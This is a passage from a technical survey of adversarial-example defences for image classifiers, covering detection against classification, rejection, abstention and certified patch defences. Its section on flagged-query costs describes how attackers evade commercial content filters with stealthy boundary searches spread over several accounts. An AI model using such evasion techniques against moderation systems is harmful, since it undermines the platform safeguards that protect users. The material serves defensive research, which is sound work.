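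Honest users also send similar images, such as several photographs of the same scene, so a stricter threshold causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off between detection and false alarms is a basic feature of the method, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures.

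### The cost of a flagged query

Even without a history of queries, an operator can punish users whose inputs it rejects. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these rejections separately when they measure the cost of an attack. They study filters for banned content, where a flagged query is one that the filter labels as bad. The attacker's total cost is

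$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number the filter flags, $c_0$ is the base cost of each query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. The same formula applies to an anomaly detector if its alarms lead to a penalty.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Facebook, for example, lets users upload 1,000 photographs to an album but restricts them from posting for a day after seven rule violations. The existing attacks they tested did not account for this difference, and the classifier flagged at least half of the attacks' queries.

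An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by changing how they search for the decision boundary. Binary search finds the boundary quickly, but about half of its queries are flagged. Starting on the safe side and moving in small steps takes many more queries, but only the last one is flagged. In a test on a commercial filter for sexual images, combining this approach with a rule for abandoning unpromising searches reduced flagged queries from 172 to 79, while total queries rose only from 225 to 311. If each account could be used for seven flagged queries, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

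The benefit is less certain for attacks that keep the ℓ2 distance small. One existing attack on ImageNet needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. A stealthier version had about 610 queries flagged, but it made about 1.1 million ordinary ones. With these numbers, the stealthier version is better for the attacker only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making more than about 3,300 extra ordinary ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier stealthy attacks and calls for attacks that take both kinds of query into account.

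*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is probably right if the queries all come from one account, but it is less clear when the attacker spreads 79 of them over 12 accounts on a site that receives millions of images. An attacker who can train a substitute model without querying the real system can avoid the problem entirely by developing the attack on the substitute, though Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often.

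### Where an uninformed attacker is a fair assumption

The Penn State assumption is reasonable for a detector that an organisation builds and runs internally, provided that the design stays private, the attacker cannot obtain a copy, and alarms have no effect that the attacker can see in time to exploit. A bank that reviews scanned documents overnight could meet these conditions. Because designs can leak, the bank should still test its detector with attacks developed on a substitute detector.

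The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the detector is weaker for a public website that visibly rejects uploads. The attacker may not know the design at first, but can learn from the rejections for as long as they can keep opening new accounts. Each failed attempt gives them information but also risks getting them noticed. A site that checks identities before opening accounts is therefore in a much stronger position than one where anyone can quickly open a dozen.

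The assumption fails for products that the attacker can buy. An attacker who owns the same phone or car can test its detector in private as often as the device allows, and no operator sees the flagged queries. The attacker may also be able to extract the detector and study it directly. The assumption also fails for any detector whose trained model is public. In both cases, the defender should judge a detector by its results against a fully informed attacker, as researchers already do for robust classifiers.

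## Whether detection is an easier problem than classification

Detection looks easier than classification, even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an image, while a robust classifier has to identify what the image showed before the attack. To test this intuition, Tramèr asks readers to compare two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The second is that a system that can reject inputs has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255.

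Most researchers would doubt the claim about the classifier, because the best one trained without extra data reached only about 79% at that radius in 2021. The claim about the detector is harder to judge, because detectors have no long-standing records to compare it with. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter, by showing how to turn a detector that works at radius ε into a classifier that works at ε/2.

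### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr uses "detector" to mean the whole system, including the classifier. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within ε.

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
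3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean image *x*, and an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come back empty, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

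$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

Every input within ε of *x* that the detector accepts has the correct label, including $x'$. The search can therefore use any accepted input it finds, even if that isn't the original image or the nearest accepted one. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε, and its clean accuracy is no lower than the detector's.

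### An example on a line

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, class A sits at 0, class B sits at 1.2 and ε is 1. The detector accepts only inputs within 0.1 of either point and labels them with that point's class. An attacker who starts at 0 would have to reach 1.1 to get the label B, and one who starts at 1.2 would have to reach 0.1 to get the label A. Both moves cover a distance of 1.1, which is more than ε, so the detector is robust on both points.

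The classifier built from the detector should withstand moves of up to 0.5. The detector rejects the input 0.5, and the classifier searches from 0 to 1. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs between 0 and 0.1, so the classifier answers A. This is correct because an attacker limited to a move of 0.5 could have reached this input only from 0.

Given the input 0.7, the classifier searches from 0.2 to 1.2, finds accepted inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, and labels the input B. That label is correct if the attacker started at 1.2 but wrong if the attacker started at 0, although that would be a move of 0.7, which is larger than the classifier can handle. The detector handles both cases by rejecting the input. No classifier could match the detector at radius 1, because the correct label for 0.7 depends on where the attacker started. On this line, every classifier fails once the radius reaches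 0.6, half the distance between the classes.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits the digit 0 as 000 and the digit 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two of the three digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. Picking the closest codeword corrects a single flip, such as 000 becoming 010, but if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. Tramèr's construction is a version of this correction method, with clean images as the codewords and the attack as the noise.

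### Turning a classifier into a detector

The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector labels the input with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves *x* by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered input. The midpoint between the original and altered inputs is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gets the midpoint wrong too and is therefore not robust on *x* at ε/2.

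Suppose a classifier on the line answers A below 0.6 and B from 0.6 upwards. The detector built from it rejects inputs within 0.5 of the boundary, or roughly everything from 0.1 to 1.1. The original detector rejected the same inputs between the two classes. But the new detector accepts −50 as an A because it is far from the boundary, while the original rejected it as abnormal.

Tramèr states both results for any distance measure, but the reverse proof needs an input halfway between two others, which doesn't always exist under some measures. If distance is the number of changed pixels, for example, no image is halfway between two images that differ in one pixel. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances don't have this problem.

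The reverse construction also raises false alarms, because it rejects every clean image that an attacker could push over a boundary with a change of ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labels about 20% of images correctly when they are clean but not under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would work at 16/255, but it would reject all of those images even when unaltered, which is a higher false alarm rate than even ADA's.

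### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made an unreported breakthrough or the results are overstated. He took fourteen detectors tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and compared each one's claimed robustness at radius ε with that of a leading classifier at ε/2. For twelve of them, the implied classifier outperformed the leading one.

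Many designers had published only false alarm and miss rates. Tramèr converted these into a cautious estimate:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate})$$

One CIFAR-10 detector, for instance, had a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, and its classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. The formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 4, while the comparison classifier reached 10% at a radius of 2. The 56% figure is conservative because the formula counts an image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector also flags it.

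The table shows seven of the comparisons.

| Test set and radius of the claim | Claimed robust accuracy with detection (at least) | Comparison classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 (ADA) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
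| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the twelve implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. Most were, but three were ahead by fewer than ten points, and one of those by only two. The claims for the two detectors that passed the check were more modest, but not necessarily right.

At least one claim about detection can't hold against a worst-case attacker. The results reported for one detector for digit images imply at least 74% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. That radius is much larger than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a genuine image of another digit, which a detector would have no basis for rejecting.

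Tramèr attributes most of the inflated numbers to weak testing. The designers had usually shown that their detectors caught certain fixed attacks, and he treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. That reading is harsh on designers who claimed only to catch those attacks. But many concluded that their detectors were robust in general, and other researchers later broke several of those detectors.

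### The claim for ADA

ADA is the most important case here because it comes from Miller's group. Tramèr lists its robust accuracy as 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best classifier he knew of reached 30%.

The 75% appears to come from Miller and colleagues' test with an attacker who knew the detector and succeeded about 25% of the time. If so, it leaves out ADA's false alarms (14% of clean images) and the classifier's mistakes on clean images (about 10.5%), both of which Tramèr's own definition counts as errors. Putting all three error rates into his formula gives about 50%, compared with 58% in the earlier, less cautious estimate. Both figures are at least 20 points above the record, so Tramèr's objection holds, though the implied breakthrough is smaller than he says.

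The 30% may be too high, because Tramèr measured the CIFAR-10 classifier with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Classifiers have improved since then, but probably not by enough to close the gap. RobustBench ranks ℓ2 classifiers at a radius of 0.5, so it has no newer figure for 1.45, but progress at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 gives a rough idea. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, give the CIFAR-10 record at that radius as 66.6%. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since reached 74.97%, a gain of about 8 points. A similar gain at the ℓ2 radius of 1.45 would bring the record to about 38%, still well below the corrected figure for ADA. This is only a guess, because progress at the larger radius could have been faster or slower.

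Two of the other CIFAR-10 claims in the table can be checked more firmly. The detector with 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, and the one with 80% at 26/255 implies a classifier with 80% at 13/255. Robust accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so both implied classifiers would have at least 80% at 8/255, where even the newest classifiers in this comparison reach at most about 75%.

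The likeliest explanation for ADA's score is that Miller and colleagues' search for successful attacks was too crude.

### Certified detectors and certified classifiers

Weak attacks can't inflate the results of a certified defence, because its score counts only images for which a program has proved that no change within the radius succeeds. Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both tested on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes.

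| ℓ∞ radius | Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | – |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | – | 32% |

If detection and classification differ only by a factor of two in the radius, the detector's score at 8/255 should be close to the classifier's at 4/255. The detector scores 37% and the classifier 39%. When both radii are doubled, to 16/255 and 8/255, the scores are 32% and 33%. The detector reaches these scores without any infeasible search.

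The match is striking, but it rests on two pairs of numbers from two methods. Tramèr also warns that the theorem is less informative about certified defences. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an existing robust classifier by checking every image within the radius, so it wouldn't be surprising if an infeasible certified classifier beat the practical ones.

A defender choosing between a detector and a classifier would compare them at the same perturbation radius, because installing a detector doesn't double the attacker's limit. At 8/255, the detector scores 37% and the classifier 33%, so the option to reject adds four points.

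### What twice the radius is worth

The gain is only four points because the certified classifier loses little accuracy as the radius doubles. Other classifiers lose much more. The classifier Tramèr used for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 66% at a radius of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2. Someone with unlimited computing time could use the reverse construction to turn it into a detector that scores 66% at a radius of 1.7. The classifier itself must score between 10% and 30% at that radius, so the option to reject would add at least 36 points.

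Tramèr writes that the option to detect attacks helps robustness little or not at all. That fits the certified results but is too strong for the others, since doubling the radius can turn a defence that usually works into one that usually fails. However, the 66% figure is for a detector that nobody can run and that would reject many clean images.

The advantage also shrinks if honest users need answers to slightly altered inputs. Chen and colleagues, who object to free rejections, prove a more general version of the reverse construction for tasks with two classes. Suppose a rejection counts as an error whenever the change is smaller than a share α of the radius. Their system takes an ordinary or robust classifier and rejects every input within δε of its decision boundary. Its error rate is then no higher than the original classifier's at the radius

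$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\;(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}$$

The best choice of δ makes the two terms equal, which gives $\varepsilon' = \tfrac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$. If rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty, α is 0 and the classifier only has to be robust at half the radius, as in Tramèr's theorem. If α is 0.5, it has to be robust at three quarters of the radius. If α is 1, every rejection counts as an error and the advantage disappears. Chen and colleagues also show that no method can beat this bound on every task.

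In the example on the line, the detector could accept inputs up to almost 0.2 from each class and still be robust at radius 1. If it accepted inputs any further away, an attacker could move an input from one class into the other's accepted zone by shifting it 1 or less.

Chen and colleagues used this analysis to design a practical system called CPR. They report that it reduced the total loss from wrong labels and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

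### A classifier that nobody can run

One objection to Tramèr is that his classifier is no practical substitute for a detector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at a radius of 4/255 each can move by up to four steps in either direction. That leaves up to 9^3072 images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted images because the region that a deep network accepts has no simple shape. A defender with an excellent detector might therefore be unable to get correct labels from it.

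Tramèr answers that the construction uses the trained detector as it is, so the classifier needs no training examples beyond those used for the detector. He thinks robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data, which more computation wouldn't make up for. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. He also notes that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but this robustness doesn't carry over well to new images. If unlimited computation doesn't help with this, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy would be as surprising if it were computationally infeasible as if it were feasible.

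Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing power also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that, for certain tasks, every classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some radius. Tramèr's theorem implies that every detector with high clean accuracy must do badly at twice that radius.

For some tasks, though, the obstacle is computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, construct a task for which a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the task if a standard assumption of cryptography holds. Tramèr accepts that his theorem doesn't show that a detector for such a task would be hard to learn. He doubts that photographs are like this, because people easily recognise slightly altered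 photographs, so some efficient process for doing so must exist.

Tramèr's argument about data looks weaker now than it did in 2022. The current CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench learned mostly from synthetic images. If the program that generated them had learned only from the real CIFAR-10 images, the improvement came from computation rather than new data. But that computation happens during training, while Tramèr's classifier does its extra work when it labels an input. The evidence on extra computation at that stage supports him. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra work on each incoming image. Under adaptive attacks, none of these defences improved on ordinary robust classifiers, and all were slower.

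Palumbo and colleagues used the theorem to build a defence. They let the defender see the incoming images, which are unlabelled and may already have been attacked, before choosing a model. Their system then applies Tramèr's reverse construction and rejects images within ε/3 of the decision boundary. In theory, rejection triples the size of the attack that this approach can withstand, although the defender may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the record for classifiers was 66.6%. The best classifier on RobustBench now does almost as well without rejecting anything or seeing the test images in advance.

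The theorem assumes a worst-case attacker, so it doesn't apply to a detector that works only because the attacker doesn't know about it. ADA's better results against uninformed attackers don't imply a robust classifier, because other changes within the same radius might have succeeded. An organisation that can keep its detector secret may therefore find detection easier than classification. The proof also requires a true distance measure, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches whose size is measured by the area they cover.

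### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser put no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. They treat the problem as a three-round game.

1. A trainer produces a model and sends it to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends back an input, or a batch of them, of any kind.
3. The defender responds.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise a flag, and the defence succeeds if the model's own answers are correct or the defender raises the flag. In defence by mitigation, the defender also gives new answers, and the defence succeeds if those answers are correct or the defender raises the flag. Under both definitions, the model must be accurate on normal inputs, the defender must rarely flag normal inputs, and the defence must have only a small probability of failing. The attacker has a realistic amount of computing time. The attacker and the defender can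 draw labelled examples of their own, but far fewer than the trainer can.

For classification, a defender who has either detection or mitigation can build the other. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender returns the model's labels along with the detector's flag. A defender who starts with mitigation can compare its labels with the model's and raise a flag if too many differ. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigation's labels are right and the model's are wrong, they must differ.

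This is essentially the detector described earlier, which runs two classifiers and flags inputs on which they disagree. Gluch and Goldwasser's definitions limit its false alarms by requiring accurate answers and few flags on normal inputs. Their conversion is also fast. Unlike Tramèr's, it needs neither a distance measure nor an infeasible search.

However, Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence solves an easier problem than Tramèr's result does. Their mitigating defender may still flag an input instead of labelling it, so a system that rejects every attacked input counts as a successful mitigation. Tramèr's classifier has to label every input, which is why it needs the search. Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence doesn't help a car that needs the label "stop sign" for a defaced sign. They also assume an honest trainer, so the result doesn't cover backdoors the trainer planted.

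The equivalence doesn't hold for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs. Two good summaries of the same article will usually differ, so a defender who flagged every disagreement would flag nearly everything. Comparing outputs is only one way to detect an attack, but Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for at least one generative task, mitigation works and no efficient detection method does.

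In their task, every input has a level of difficulty. A correct answer to an input at level *k* is also an input, at least √*k* (rounded down) levels higher. For example, a correct answer to an input at level 10,000 must be at level 10,100 or above. Learning to answer inputs up to level *k* takes a number of training examples roughly proportional to *k*. An attacker can therefore find a hard input by feeding the model's answers back into it until they reach a level that its training didn't cover. If the trainer used *K* examples, this takes on the order of √*K* rounds.

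Half of the normal inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level. The attacker encrypts the hard input too, so the detector can't tell it from a normal one or check whether the model's answer is valid. A mitigating defender doesn't need to do either. It draws about √*K* fresh examples, where *K* is the number the trainer used, and uses them to compute a valid answer without decrypting the input. If *K* is a million, the defender needs on the order of a thousand. Detection remains impossible even if the detector can draw far more examples than the trainer did.

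Here mitigation, or giving a correct answer despite the attack, is easier than detecting the attack, contrary to the usual intuition. Detection can't be the easier of the two under these definitions, because a defender with a working detector can always return the model's answer along with the flag. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) links the difference between the two kinds of task to the number of possible outputs, which is small in classification. The separation depends on several cryptographic assumptions, and Gluch and Goldwasser designed the task to produce it, so we can't infer from it whether detection is harder than mitigation for an everyday task such as summarising an article.

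## Attacks with no limit on distance, where rejection provably helps

Robust accuracy has no clear meaning without a limit on how far the attacker may change an input. The attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A classifier that answers "dog" would be right, but robust accuracy would count the answer as an error. The attacker could also send static, which has no correct label. The goal is still clear for a system that can reject inputs. It should be right whenever it answers and rarely reject clean inputs.

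Real attackers use this freedom. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who get explicit images past filters by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. It also gives two reasons why no classifier can be guaranteed to label arbitrary inputs correctly, even if every input has one correct label. First, the training data may contain no information about inputs far from them. For example, if all the training examples are the same image, the classifier can only guess the labels of other images. Second, an attacker who finds even one input that the classifier gets wrong can send it a thousand times.

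Rejection solves the first problem. The second also requires the system to look at many inputs together, because a repeated input can look normal on its own.

### Learning which inputs to reject

In Goldwasser and colleagues' main setting, the learner gets *n* labelled examples drawn at random from the clean inputs and trains an ordinary classifier *h* on them. The attacker then takes *n* new clean inputs and replaces any number of them with any inputs they choose. The attacker knows the training data, the correct labels, *h* and the learner's method. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject.

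The labels are yes or no, and the correct labelling rule must belong to a family of rules given to the learner. The family's VC dimension *d*, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible combination. For rules of the form "yes from *a* to *b*, no elsewhere", *d* is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

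The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for a rule that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and label the remaining inputs with *h*.

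The correct rule is always one of the candidates in step 2, since *h* fits the training data perfectly. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search would find at least that much disagreement and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few clean test inputs, which come from the same source.

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct rule is "yes from 44 to 66". The training examples 50 and 60 are labelled yes, and 10, 20, 30, 40, 70, 80 and 90 are labelled no. The learner picks "yes from 50 to 60" as *h* and sets ε to 10%. Of the 20 test inputs, 14 are clean. Two of these, 43 and 67, fall in the gaps between yes and no examples, where the training data don't determine the label. The attacker sets the other six inputs to 45, which *h* wrongly labels no.

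The search finds "yes from 43 to 67", which fits all nine training examples and disagrees with *h* on eight of the 20 inputs. Rejectron rejects all eight. They include all six attacks, but also 43 and 67, which *h* had labelled correctly. Every rule that fits the training data agrees with *h* on the other twelve, so Rejectron stops. A classifier with no option to reject would have made six mistakes. Another interval wouldn't have helped unless it happened to match the correct one, because the attacker could have picked a different number in a gap.

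If the attacker had sent nothing and the other six inputs had been clean ones outside the gaps, only two of the 20 would have been in dispute. That does not exceed the 10% limit, so Rejectron would have accepted everything. It would also accept the input 1,000 and output "no", because no interval that fits the training data includes it. An anomaly detector would probably flag 1,000 and accept 45.

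### How strong the guarantee is

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's errors make up at most a share ε of the batch, and so do the clean inputs it rejects, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For intervals, with δ at 1%, this gives 7.6% when *n* is 10,000 and 0.9% when *n* is a million. The learner can accept more false rejections to make fewer errors, or the reverse. For some families, no method can do much better, because the two shares must add up to at least a constant times √(*d*/*n*). Halving them therefore takes about four times as much data, whereas ordinary learning needs about twice as much.

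The limit on false rejections holds whatever the attacker sends. An attacker who wants the system to stop answering can still get their altered inputs rejected, but the unaltered inputs that are rejected can make up at most a share ε of the whole batch.

The limit on errors is much less useful when attacks are rare, because it applies to the batch as a whole. In the earlier example, 100 inputs in a million were attacks. With a limit of 0.9%, Rejectron may make about 9,000 errors, so all 100 attacks could succeed without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore better suited to uses that can tolerate some successful attacks, such as spam filtering, than to those where a single one does serious harm.

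The guarantee also doesn't extend to modern image classifiers. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the formula gives more than 100% once *d* exceeds about 1,500, and networks with millions of weights are far beyond that. Goldwasser and colleagues did run a small test on handwritten letters, using a variant that needs no labels to decide what to reject. In one version, they filled the test batch with many copies of a classifier's mistakes. In another, they trained the classifier on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the batch. The system stayed accurate and rejected most of the repeated mistakes and capitals.

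### Large moves in random directions

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves a sharper contrast between systems that can reject and systems that can't. It assumes that a small change to an image can move its activations any distance without changing the correct label, but only in random directions that the attacker doesn't choose.

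A classifier that has to label every point then fails on at least one class. For nearly all inputs of that class, moving in a random direction leads to a wrong label with a probability of almost one half. This is because at least one class fills no more than half of a huge ball around all the clean activations. An attacker who moves an input of that class far enough in a random direction therefore has about even odds of reaching another class. Changing the decision boundary to protect this class exposes a different one.

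With rejection, a simple rule is enough. The system finds the nearest training example, uses its label if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise rejects the input. To cause a wrong label, the attacker has to come within τ of a training example from another class. In a space with many dimensions, a random line almost never passes that close. Balcan and colleagues bound the chance of success by

$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-k/D}}\right)^{D-k}$$

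Here *m* is the number of training examples, *r* is the distance from the original input to the nearest one of another class, *D* is the number of activations, *k* is the number of random directions the attacker can combine, and *c* is a constant. With 50 activations, 50,000 training examples, one random direction and *cτ* equal to half of *r*, the chance is below one in a billion. With 40 random directions instead, the formula gives more than 1, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

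The result depends on the attacker being limited to random directions. An attacker who can choose the direction, as in the attacks on activations described earlier, can move directly towards a training example of the class they want. Tramèr's half-radius theorem doesn't contradict the gap, since it concerns attackers limited by distance rather than by direction.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

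Rejectron needs a whole batch of inputs before it can decide which to reject. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that has to respond to each input as it arrives. The clean inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution, and the attacker may insert any number of others. After each response the learner finds out the correct label, but never whether the input was clean. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but a rejection counts only if the input was clean.

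Suppose a rule answers yes above a single threshold between 0 and 1, and no below it. The attacker keeps sending the midpoint of the range in which the threshold could still lie. A learner that has to answer can be wrong every time, however long the attack lasts, because each mistake halves the range but never reduces it to a point. After 20 mistakes, the range is less than a millionth wide, and a learner that can reject starts rejecting everything inside it. If clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it rejects fewer than one in a million of them.

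Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the best bounds so far for families with any finite VC dimension. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, then over *T* inputs

$$\text{wrong answers} \le \frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \text{expected false rejections} \le \frac{2T}{\beta}$$

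where β is a setting that the learner chooses. For a single threshold, a million inputs and β equal to *T*, that means at most 48 wrong answers and an average of at most two false rejections, however many inputs the attacker inserted. Goel and colleagues' earlier limit on errors grew with *d*² instead of *d*.

Few learners know the distribution of clean inputs exactly. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner without this knowledge can keep wrong answers and false rejections to the order of √(*dT*) each, provided that the attacker fixes all the insertions in advance. With *d* = 1 and a million inputs, that is on the order of a thousand each. They also prove that for every *d* there is at least one family on which no learner can reduce both numbers by more than a constant factor.

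For attackers who react to the learner's answers, the similar results cover only certain families and include large extra terms. For linear rules with *p* features, the extra term is of order *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*. With two features and a million inputs, this is about 16 million, so the bound is useless at this scale unless the hidden constant is tiny.

All these results also assume that the learner finds out the correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and soon afterwards computes the answer. Some of their methods need no label after a rejection, but a website that sorts photographs seldom learns the correct label even for the ones it accepts.

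### Certified defences against patches

An attacker with a sticker can change one region of an image in any way, but not the rest. Defenders can use this restriction to prove results for deep networks on full-size photographs, by masking part of the image and checking whether the label changes.

Certified detection means that every patched version of an image provably gets either the correct label or an alarm. The basic method uses masks large enough, and placed closely enough, that any patch up to a given size fits completely under at least one of them.

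1. Classify the whole image.
2. Classify one copy of it for each mask.
3. Raise an alarm if any copy gets a different label from the whole image.

Suppose all the masked copies of a clean stop sign get the label "stop sign". If an attacker adds a patch that changes the label to "speed limit", one of the masks hides the patch completely. That copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean sign, so it gets the label "stop sign". The labels differ, so the system raises an alarm.

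Certified recovery means that every patched version provably gets the correct label. To work out which of the disagreeing copies has the correct label, the system adds every possible second mask to each of them. If the first mask hides the patch, the label stays "stop sign" whatever the second mask covers. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask will hide it and change the label back. The system therefore uses the label of a copy whose label never changes.

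This proof works if the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The same condition would be enough to detect two patches instead of recovering from one, a gap similar to the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. Any image that passes the two-mask check also passes the one-mask check, so with the same network and masks, recovery cannot certify more images than detection. Recovery also takes more computation, since 36 masks make 630 pairs.

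In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid the second round by placing the masks so that *k* of them hide the patch wherever it is. They report certifying up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser, the standard two-mask method. If the masked copies get different labels, their system picks a label that appears exactly *k* times, or takes a majority vote if no label does. An attack that left the correct label on *k* + 1 copies would trigger the vote, so the guarantee depends on ruling out such attacks.

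*PatchCensor* (2021) argues for detection partly because recovery is sometimes impossible, such as when the patch hides the object itself. But the basic detection method usually can't certify such an image either, because the mask that covers the patch also covers the object. The masked copy of the clean image is then likely to get a different label and set off a false alarm.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

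*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called HiCert and collects results for competing detectors. HiCert also raises an alarm if the network's confidence on any masked copy is below a threshold. It can therefore certify a clean image even when the network mislabels some masked copies, as long as it does so with low confidence.

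For recovery, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new results for PatchCURE, which it describes as the leading masking method, and older results for others. ViP appears under both headings because its designers built a version for each task.

The table covers square patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. False alarms are given as a share of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The ViP figure is calculated from ViP's two accuracies.

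| Method | Clean accuracy before rejection | False alarms | Clean images labelled correctly and accepted | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: ViP | 83.7% | 11% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Detection: basic one-mask test | 82.5% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Detection: HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 82.5% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 77.9% |
| Detection: HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.5% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 82.0% |
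| Recovery: PatchCURE | 81.4% | none | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Recovery: ViP | 70.8% | none | 70.8% | 41.4% |

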